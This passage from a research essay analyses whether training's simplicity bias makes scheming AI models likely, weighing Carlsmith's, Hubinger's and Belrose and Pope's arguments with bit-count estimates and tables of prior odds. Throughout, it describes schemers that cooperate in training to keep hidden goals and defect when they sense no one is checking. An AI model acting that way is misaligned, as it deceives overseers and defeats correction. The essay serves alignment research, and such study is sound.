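Carlsmith also estimates how large the saving could be. Suppose a model has 2^50 (about 10^15) concepts that could become goals. A 50-bit pointer is long enough to pick out any one of them, so an efficient code needs at most 50 bits per concept on average. If the simplest goal of a non-schemer has a pointer of about average length, it takes at most 50 bits more than the simplest goal of a schemer. At one weight per bit, the difference is 50 weights, or one twenty-billionth of the capacity of a model with a trillion weights. Carlsmith concludes that the difference is plausibly very small.

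The estimate depends little on the number of concepts, since a thousand times as many would add only ten bits. It depends more on the assumption that the non-schemer's pointer has about average length. Some pointers could be much longer than the 50-bit average, and a non-schemer might need one of those.

Whether 50 bits is a small difference depends on why simplicity matters. Carlsmith finds one reason most convincing: a simpler algorithm leaves more weights free for other work, which could increase the model's reward. In that case, the share of capacity is what matters, and 50 weights in a trillion should hardly make a difference. But if random weights produce functions with probability 2^(-aK), the share of capacity is irrelevant. Carlsmith doesn't assume that training selects models in proportion to their simplicity, so the 50-bit estimate is compatible with either conclusion.

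### Converting bits into odds

Suppose two models earn the same reward, and one takes K bits to describe while the other takes K + d. With an exponential prior, the simpler model is 2^(ad) times as likely whatever the value of K, so it makes no difference how much knowledge the two models share. With a prior that falls as K^(-3), the factor is

(K + d)³ / K³ = (1 + d/K)³,

which is about 1 + 3d/K. Here the shared knowledge makes all the difference, because d is tiny compared with K. The table takes K to be a billion bits, about the length of a model with a billion weights at one bit per weight.

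| View | Factor | Goal 50 bits simpler | Goal 5 bits simpler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, a = 2/3 | 2^(2d/3) | 10^10 | 10 |
| Exponential, a = 1 | 2^d | 10^15 | 32 |
| Exponential, a = 2 | 2^(2d) | 10^30 | 1,024 |
| Polynomial in length, K^(-3) | (1 + d/K)³ | 1.00000015 | 1.000000015 |
| Learning coefficient, n^(-λ) | n^(difference in λ) | depends on λ, not d | depends on λ, not d |
| Kernel norm | none from description length | – | – |
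| Path-dependent training | none from description length | – | – |

At a = 1, a 50-bit advantage makes a goal 2^50, or about 10^15, times more likely under the prior. At a = 2/3, roughly the strength illustrated by the tanh network that generalized poorly, the factor is about ten billion. If the prior has this form and data are scarce, a has to be close to 1 or above for the network to generalize, so the true factor is unlikely to be much below 10^15. Small differences in a near 1 matter far less here than they do for generalization, since lowering a from 1 to 0.997 reduces the 50-bit factor by only about 10%. Raising a to 2 squares the factor.

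Under the polynomial prior, the simpler goal would be twice as likely only if the more complicated one took about 260 million more bits to specify. Carlsmith's comparison with the model's total capacity gives the right impression under this prior.

The three exponential rows are much closer together at five bits. A factor of 10 or 32 is large enough to matter, but a modest difference in how easily training reaches the two goals could cancel it. To cancel a 50-bit saving at a = 1, that difference would have to favor the more complex goal by a factor of a million billion.

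Hubinger also uses bits, but to measure odds rather than description length. If training favors schemers by 10 bits, Hubinger thinks something as simple as combining several models might correct it, whereas 10,000 bits might require a fundamentally different training process. When a commenter asked about doubling or quadrupling the pressure against deception, Hubinger replied that this was "only 1-2 bits" and that a gap that small would be surprising in almost any training setup. Bits of odds equal bits of description only at a = 1. At a = 2/3, a goal has to be 15 bits simpler to gain 10 bits of odds, and under the polynomial prior no realistic reduction in description length would gain even one.

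### Pricing a goal by its learning coefficient

Under the n^(−λ) law from singular learning theory, the simpler of two equally accurate solutions is favored by a factor of n^(Δλ), where n is the number of training examples and Δλ is the difference between the solutions' learning coefficients.

Take a million examples. A weight that affects the predictions in its own way adds 1/2 to λ, which divides the probability by 1,000, or about 10 bits. If the simpler goal needs five fewer such weights, the difference in λ is 2.5 and the factor is

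(10^6)^2.5 = 10^15,

almost the same as for 50 bits at a = 1. For a 5-bit saving, the corresponding difference in λ is 0.25, which gives a factor of about 32. With 100 million examples, the same differences in λ would give 10^20 and 100.

These matches come from choosing λ to fit. If we take Carlsmith's 50 weights literally, and each affects the predictions in its own way, the difference in λ is 25 and the factor is 10^150. If both pointers use the same number of weights, set to different values but equally sensitive to small changes, the difference in λ is zero and the factor is 1. A count of 50 bits doesn't determine which case applies.

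### Preferences that don't count bits

A kernel norm and description length rank functions differently. To compare a schemer with a non-schemer under a kernel norm, we would need to know how the norm ranks their behavior across all inputs, including those where the schemer stops cooperating. We can't infer that from the length of the goal's description.

Path-dependent training doesn't provide a factor either. Hubinger describes a high path-dependence world, where the final model depends on the sequence of changes that training makes, and similar runs can produce very different models. As evidence for this view, he cites copies of BERT, an early language model, that performed very differently on other tests after fine-tuning on the same data. As evidence for low path dependence, he cites grokking and the match that Mingard and colleagues found between gradient descent and random sampling.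 Hubinger leaned slightly toward low path dependence but considered both plausible.

Hubinger expects scheming in a high path-dependence world too, for reasons unrelated to description length. Early in training, a model acquires rough goals that only correlate with reward. Later it learns how training works. Correcting its goals would take many small steps, each with a smaller gain in reward. But if training extends one of its existing goals into the distant future, the model has a reason to do whatever earns reward now, and its performance improves at once. The model keeps whichever goal it happened to have, which needn't be especially simple.

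The two accounts therefore predict schemers with different goals. Carlsmith notes that if simplicity alone determines the goal, a schemer should have an extremely simple one, whether or not it came up in training. For example, if "maximize hydrogen" were the simplest long-term goal, a model trained only to collect gold coins could end up trying to maximize hydrogen. Carlsmith doubts this and expects a schemer's goal to have some connection to its training.

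A very strong preference for simplicity could also remove a common motive for scheming. A schemer is usually assumed to perform well so that training won't change its goal. But Carlsmith points out that good performance doesn't protect the goal if training keeps replacing goals with simpler ones anyway.

### Scheming has its own costs

The formula 2^(ad) assumes that the goal is the only difference between the two models. A schemer also has to reason about why reward is useful and when to stop cooperating, and Carlsmith thinks that this could require additional weights. If the extra machinery takes e bits, the factor becomes

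2^(a(d − e)).

With d = 50 and e = 60, the non-schemer is 1,024 times as likely at a = 1 and about a million times as likely at a = 2. An exponential prior magnifies a small difference in either direction. If the goal saves five bits, six bits of extra machinery outweigh that saving. Hubinger's assumption that every model needs the same planning procedure amounts to setting e to zero.

Carlsmith guesses that the drawbacks of the extra reasoning substantially outweigh the benefits of a simpler goal. Some of these drawbacks affect time and performance rather than description length, so they don't belong in e. They would act through the reward or through a separate preference for faster computation.

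*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, a more recent essay, treats simplicity, the number of possible goals, speed and the path of training as separate influences. It notes that simplicity arguments have usually considered only the goal, not all the weights involved in pursuing it. In one of its examples, simplicity counts against schemers, because a schemer needs a mechanism to make it stop pursuing reward in the right circumstances. If those circumstances never arise in training, a model without that mechanism would be simpler and earn just as much reward. That model would pursue reward for its own sake, so it wouldn't be a schemer, but it still wouldn't be what the developers wanted.

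The essay also notes that the goal developers intend may earn less reward than others if the reward signal is flawed. The data then favor a different goal, and the factors in the table, which assume equal reward, are only part of the comparison.

### From one goal to all of them

Each factor in the table compares two individual goals. The odds that training produces *some* schemer also depend on how many goals of each kind there are at each description length. Hubinger's reply to *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* shows how schemers could be more likely as a group even if each one is more complicated than the simplest non-schemer.

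Suppose the only non-scheming goal takes 40 bits. A schemer's goal takes 50 bits, of which 30 make the model pursue something in the long term and the other 20 specify what. (The numbers are invented for illustration.) Any setting of those 20 bits will do, so there are 2^20 schemer goals, or about a million. Their combined weight is

2^20 × 2^(-50a),

and the weight of the non-schemer is 2^(-40a). At a = 1 the combined weight is 2^(-30), so the 20 bits that specify the goal cancel out and only the 30 required bits count. This is the case Hubinger describes.

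| Strength | One schemer goal against the non-schemer | All schemer goals against the non-schemer |
|---|---|---|
| a = 0 | 1 to 1 | 1 million to 1 |
| a = 2/3 | 1 to 100 | 10,000 to 1 |
| a = 1 | 1 to 1,024 | 1,024 to 1 |
| a = 2 | 1 to 1 million | 1 to 1 |
| a = 3 | 1 to 1 billion | 1 to 1,024 |

In this example, a stronger preference for simplicity makes scheming *less* likely. The opposite can happen in Carlsmith's case, where the simplest schemer goal is 50 bits shorter than the non-schemer's. So we can't tell whether a strong preference makes scheming more or less likely until we know the goals' description lengths.

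A weak preference doesn't necessarily make scheming unlikely either. For models of a billion bits, a prior that falls as K^(-3) is almost the same as a = 0, so a simpler goal is worth almost nothing, but schemers still have their full advantage in numbers. The cruder argument from counting goals therefore remains, and it is independent of the argument about simplicity.

The number of non-scheming goals matters just as much. Another commenter objected that Hubinger's calculation allows only one, although many goals might correlate with reward closely enough to do equally well in training. Hubinger agreed that this is a simplification. With 1,000 non-scheming goals of 40 bits instead of one, the odds at a = 1 would be about even.

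## Can evidence from generalization price a difference as small as a goal?

Evidence from generalization can't show how much a simplicity bias favors one goal over another. When a network generalizes well on a large dataset, we learn the simplicity penalty on its target only to within tens of thousands of bits, and the goals in Carlsmith's estimate differ by at most about 50 bits. Measuring accuracy more precisely wouldn't help, because two models with different goals that behave alike in training also get the same test scores. We could calculate the penalty for such a small difference if a law relating simplicity to probability held for every bit, but the support for such a law comes from averages over very small networks and from an unproved analogy with computer programs.

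### Fifty bits out of 72,000

Suppose a network learns from a million examples and gets 5% of new ones wrong. According to Buzaglo and colleagues' theorem, guess and check does at least this well if the cost of the target is below roughly

m × ε / ln 2 = 1,000,000 × 0.05 / 0.693 ≈ 72,000 bits.

Targets with description lengths of 500 bits and 70,000 bits both meet this condition. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so good generalization doesn't strictly rule out a longer description either. Adding 50 bits to the description raises the sufficient number of examples by about 700 in a million, or the guaranteed error rate by about 0.0035 percentage points. A test on 10,000 new examples measures a 5% error rate to within about 0.2 points, which is about 60 times too coarse to detect the change.

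The problem is easiest to see with a prior that is exponential on a large scale but not on a small one. Suppose we round every description length up to the next multiple of 1,000 bits and then apply 2^(-K). Rounding adds at most about 1,000 bits to any target's description length, so this "staircase" prior needs at most 1.4% more examples in the case above. Over millions of bits its strength is a = 1. But all functions on the same step are equally probable, so a goal that is 50 bits shorter than another is usually no more probable. In the one case in 20 where the two goals fall on different steps, the shorter one is 2^1000 times more probable. Under the ordinary exponential prior it would always be 2^50 times more probable, yet the two priors generalize almost equally well.

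*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* notes that bounds of this kind depend on the target's prior probability. The advantage of a simpler goal is instead a ratio between the prior probabilities of two particular functions.

### Does the law hold for every bit?

Nobody has proposed a reason why a real network's prior should have steps. The simplest reading of the evidence is that one exponential law holds throughout, including for small differences. The example of the 128-bit string with an "END" marker shows a mechanism that would produce such a law. Each additional bit of description halves the number of strings that produce the function, whether the description already has 20 bits or 100.

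The seven-input experiments support this reading better than any result about generalization does. The functions there have at most about 128 bits, so the flat curve of P(K) covers differences of a few dozen bits, which is the size that matters for goals. But the curve describes averages, and some individual functions lie far below the bound. No experiment has compared two functions 50 bits apart by counting how often each appears. Even if the more probable one came up on almost every draw, the other would appear only about once in 10^15 draws, and the largest experiment made 10^10.

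The effect of the scatter depends on its size. Suppose, for illustration, that the log-probabilities of functions with the same description length follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 bits. If we pick two functions whose lengths differ by 50 bits, the shorter one is more probable about 96% of the time at a = 1. For a difference of five bits, this falls to 57%. With a standard deviation of 200 bits, even the 50-bit difference gives only 57%. Nobody knows the scatter for functions as large as a language model. Scatter would also help whichever side has more candidate goals, because the highest log-probability among a million candidates is probably well above the average.

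The number 50 is uncertain because it depends on the description language. If switching languages can change any function's length by up to 300 bits, it can change the difference between two lengths by up to 600, more than enough to reverse which of two goals is simpler. Carlsmith notes that discussions of simplicity often ignore this constant (here, 300 bits) and doubts that ignoring it is always justified.

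*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) proposes choosing the description language by how accessible something is from the information a learner already has. Someone with nothing relevant needs the full text of *Hamlet*, someone with decompression software needs only a compressed copy, someone with an internet connection needs only a download command, and someone who has memorized the play needs only the words "Text of Hamlet". This fits the idea of a goal as a pointer to a concept in the model's world model, but it means the relevant description lengths are those in the trained model's own language. Nobody has measured them. If we infer them from how often training produces each goal, the exponential law becomes true by definition and can't predict anything.

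### Goals that never disagree in training

Goals present a harder obstacle than the precision problem discussed so far, because a schemer and an honest model can give the same answers on every training example. In the two-part code of Marty and colleagues, the difference in description length then decides between them, however much data there is. This is why people worry about a difference of a few dozen bits.

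This is also why ordinary test data can't show whether a prior favors the honest model or the schemer. The two models agree on the training examples and on any test examples from the same source, so swapping their probabilities in any prior doesn't change a single prediction on those examples. Even perfect generalization on unlimited data of this kind is equally compatible with either model being the more probable one.

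Evidence about the preference has to come from inputs on which the candidates differ. A commenter on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* recalls an experiment by Langosco and colleagues (2023) with a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. The trained agent learned to go right and ignored the coin when it was elsewhere. Moving the coin in only a couple of percent of the training episodes corrected this behavior. A preference of a few dozen bits is evidently easy to override with examples that separate the two goals, since each such example can contribute a bit or more of evidence. But the game-playing agent did not recognize that it was in training. A schemer that recognized a separating example as part of its training would give the right answer there too, so the example would no longer separate the two goals.

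### Are there true goals to fit?

Carlsmith raises a different doubt, which is that one popular explanation of the preference for simple functions doesn't carry over to a model's goals. On that explanation, patterns in the real world tend to be simple, so a learner that favors simplicity predicts better. A simpler picture of the world can be closer to the truth, but there are no "true goals" for a model to get right (setting aside some views on which morality is objective). If training favored simpler goals for this reason, it would be like believing there are no moral facts and still preferring a simpler morality because simpler theories tend to be right about other things.

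How strong this objection is depends on where the preference for simplicity comes from. If networks favor simple functions because those functions take up more of the space of weights, the preference applies whatever the weights are used for. A goal that leaves 50 more bits free than another takes up 2^50 times the volume, just as a rule about birds would. If networks instead acquire the preference in training because simple rules about the world earn more reward, we have no reason to expect the same preference among goals that all earn the same reward. The measurements on random weights favor the first account for small networks. For a model that has been through pretraining and then reinforcement learning, both accounts could be partly right, and we can't infer how they combine from the model's success at predicting facts.

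### The counting argument for overfitting

The best-known attempt to use generalization as evidence about scheming goes in the opposite direction. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, 2024) parodies the argument that schemers are likely because so many goals lead to scheming. A network that generalizes has to compute a fairly specific function, while one that overfits can do almost anything on inputs it hasn't seen. There are far more overfitting networks, so by the same reasoning we should expect training to produce one. Yet networks learn four-digit addition from 992 problems, even though the number of possible functions has about 430 million digits.

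Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, the rule that all possibilities get equal probability when we have no reason to favor any. They note that it works for dice only because people design dice to be fair. If we applied it to the angles at which a die could come to rest, we would expect dice to land on their corners. Without this principle, they see very little reason to expect scheming and put its probability at perhaps 0.1% or less.

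Evan Hubinger objected in the comments that the parody counts functions instead of bit strings. A program that memorizes the training set needs a long core, plus more bits to determine what it does on other inputs. A program that adds has a short core, and the bits after it can take any value. More bit strings therefore implement addition than memorization, so a correct count predicts generalization. Hubinger calls the absence of overfitting "the entire reason" to think deception likely, because it shows that training finds short strategies that account for a lot of data.

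We can quantify Hubinger's point by considering a network that gives the right sum for the 992 training problems and zero for every other problem. Anyone with its complete list of answers could tell which problems were in the training set, so its description must contain that information. Picking out 992 problems from 100 million takes about 18,000 bits, unless the selection follows a pattern, while a program for addition needs perhaps a few hundred. This also refutes the essay's second parody, that a simplicity preference should favor overfitting because an overfitting network can be constant outside its training set. Carlsmith replied that fitting the data and then switching to a completely different function doesn't seem simple, and the 18,000-bit estimate supports this.

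But the same number limits what Hubinger can conclude. The absence of overfitting shows that networks respond to differences of thousands of bits, as both the addition network and the staircase prior would. It can't settle, either way, whether networks also respond to a difference of 50 bits when both candidates fit everything.

Carlsmith's reply reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. Suppose we know only that Bob went to a restaurant in a city with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. A Chinese restaurant is a good guess. Then we learn that Bob played golf on another day, although the city has a thousand cinemas and only a hundred golf courses. This shows that Bob likes golf, but it should hardly change our guess about the restaurant. Likewise, to infer that networks don't scheme from the fact that they don't overfit, we would need a property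 that training favors and schemers lack. Carlsmith observes that simplicity is the obvious candidate, but that schemers may well be simple too.

Belrose and Pope suggest another candidate, the bias of networks toward functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change. A schemer would seem to go against this bias, because it has to change its behavior drastically in response to subtle signs that it could get away with misbehaving. This is a better kind of argument than counting because it starts from a measured property of networks and doesn't depend on measuring anything in bits. Its weakness is that the measurements concern changes in raw inputs such as pixels. A large model may represent "nobody is checking" as clearly as it represents the language of a text, and then a change in behavior that depends on it need not be abrupt relative to the model's internal representations.

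### Two sides of one coin?

A later commenter on the essay argued that the counting argument and the simplicity argument are the same. In the commenter's example, there are many goals like "the goal is aardvark" and "the goal is abacus", but only one "the goal is helpfulness". The string "the goal is" is also shorter than "the goal is helpfulness", and a program that stops after "is" would take whatever random bits came next in memory as its goal.

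This is right at a = 1, where the free bits cancel out, and roughly right when a is slightly lower. With 50 free bits and a = 0.97, the count outweighs the simplicity penalty by 1.5 bits, or a factor of less than three. At a = 2/3 the factor is about 100,000, and the two arguments no longer agree. The equivalence also assumes that something in the network works like the phrase "the goal is", followed by a slot that random bits can fill. Belrose and Pope deny this, and the arithmetic can't show whether they are right.

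Another commenter asked what counting adds once we weight everything by simplicity. If a coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses, almost every guess about its bias is wrong, yet we can be confident that the bias is close to 0.6. The reply was that a count always needs weights, and that most goals are still bad under any reasonable weighting. That may be true, but it is a claim about the weighting, and the disagreement is about which weighting training uses.

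*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) uses Bertrand's paradox to illustrate the difficulty. In the paradox, a triangle with equal sides is drawn inside a circle, with its corners on the circle, and then a random line is drawn from one point of the circle to another. The probability that the line is longer than a side of the triangle depends on what "random" means. It is 1/3 if we choose the line's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if we choose a random point along a radius and draw the line through it at a right angle to the radius, and 1/4 if we choose the line's midpoint at random inside the circle. The post still argues that counting gives some evidence, but less the further the count is from how developers train a model. In its example, hardly any of the possible genomes for an animal smarter than a mouse would give it legs, yet evolution produces legs all the time.

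The paradox doesn't affect P(f), because drawing random weights is a definite way of choosing a function. It arises again when we group functions by goal, because nobody has a rule for deciding which goal a network with given weights has.

### From programs to networks

Hubinger's calculation treats a model as a string of bits that a computer reads. One of the essay's authors replied that there is no reason to expect arguments about such machines to apply to neural networks. *From SLT to AIT* (Bushnaq, 2025) works out how much of this reasoning does apply. SLT is singular learning theory, and AIT is algorithmic information theory, which studies the lengths of programs.

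Bushnaq starts with a learner that averages the predictions of all programs of T bits, weighting them equally at first and reweighting them after each example. If the shortest program for the true rule has C bits, programs that follow the rule start with at least 2^(-C) of the weight, as in the example with the "END" marker. The learner's total expected loss therefore exceeds that of the true rule by at most C bits. A similar bound holds when the programs have limited time and memory.

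For a network, weights drawn evenly from a large box replace the programs. Pick any setting w* that predicts well, and find the share of the box in which the network's log-probabilities stay within ε bits of those of w* on *every* possible input. Let C now be minus the base-2 logarithm of that share. Over N examples,

expected total loss ≤ C + Nε + expected loss of w*.

With C = 10,000 bits, ε = 0.001 and a million examples, the learner's total loss is at most 11,000 bits higher than that of w*, or 0.011 bits per example.

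Unlike standard singular learning theory, the bound doesn't require new inputs to resemble old ones. It still holds if a network learns from pictures of animals outdoors and then has to classify animals indoors. That seems useful for a model that might behave differently after training, but the bound limits only the total loss, not the harm a single mistake can do. Suppose the prior favors a schemer over the honest model by 50 bits and both fit the training data. On the first input where they differ, the learner gives the honest answer a probability of about 2^-50. If someone then supplies the correct label, the learner loses about 50 bits, drops the schemer and makes no further mistakes of this kind. Its loss is still well within the 11,000 bits the bound allows, even though it schemed at the first opportunity. The bound also assumes that corrections keep arriving.

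The theorem also requires the learner to average over all possible weights, which gradient descent doesn't do, and w* to predict well on the new inputs. More importantly for goals, C measures a volume of weights, not the length of a program. To connect the two, Bushnaq conjectures that a network needs at most as many bits as the shortest program, plus a constant for simulating the computer that runs it. Bushnaq thinks this is probably false for networks in general, because the definition of a network used here is broad enough to include families of polynomials. It might hold for transformers that write out their reasoning, which can simulate a computer with limited time and memory. But Bushnaq's attempts to prove it kept producing a bound that multiplies the program's length by a factor greater than 1, because it is hard to stop unused weights from interfering with the computation.

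Bushnaq expects a converse to hold, in which a program can imitate any network with a constant number of extra bits. If both conjectures were true, volume and program length would agree to within the two constants. Each constant has to include the length of a description of one kind of machine in terms of the other, which is surely more than 50 bits. Even a proof of both conjectures would therefore not rule out a network reversing the order of two goals whose programs differ by 50 bits.
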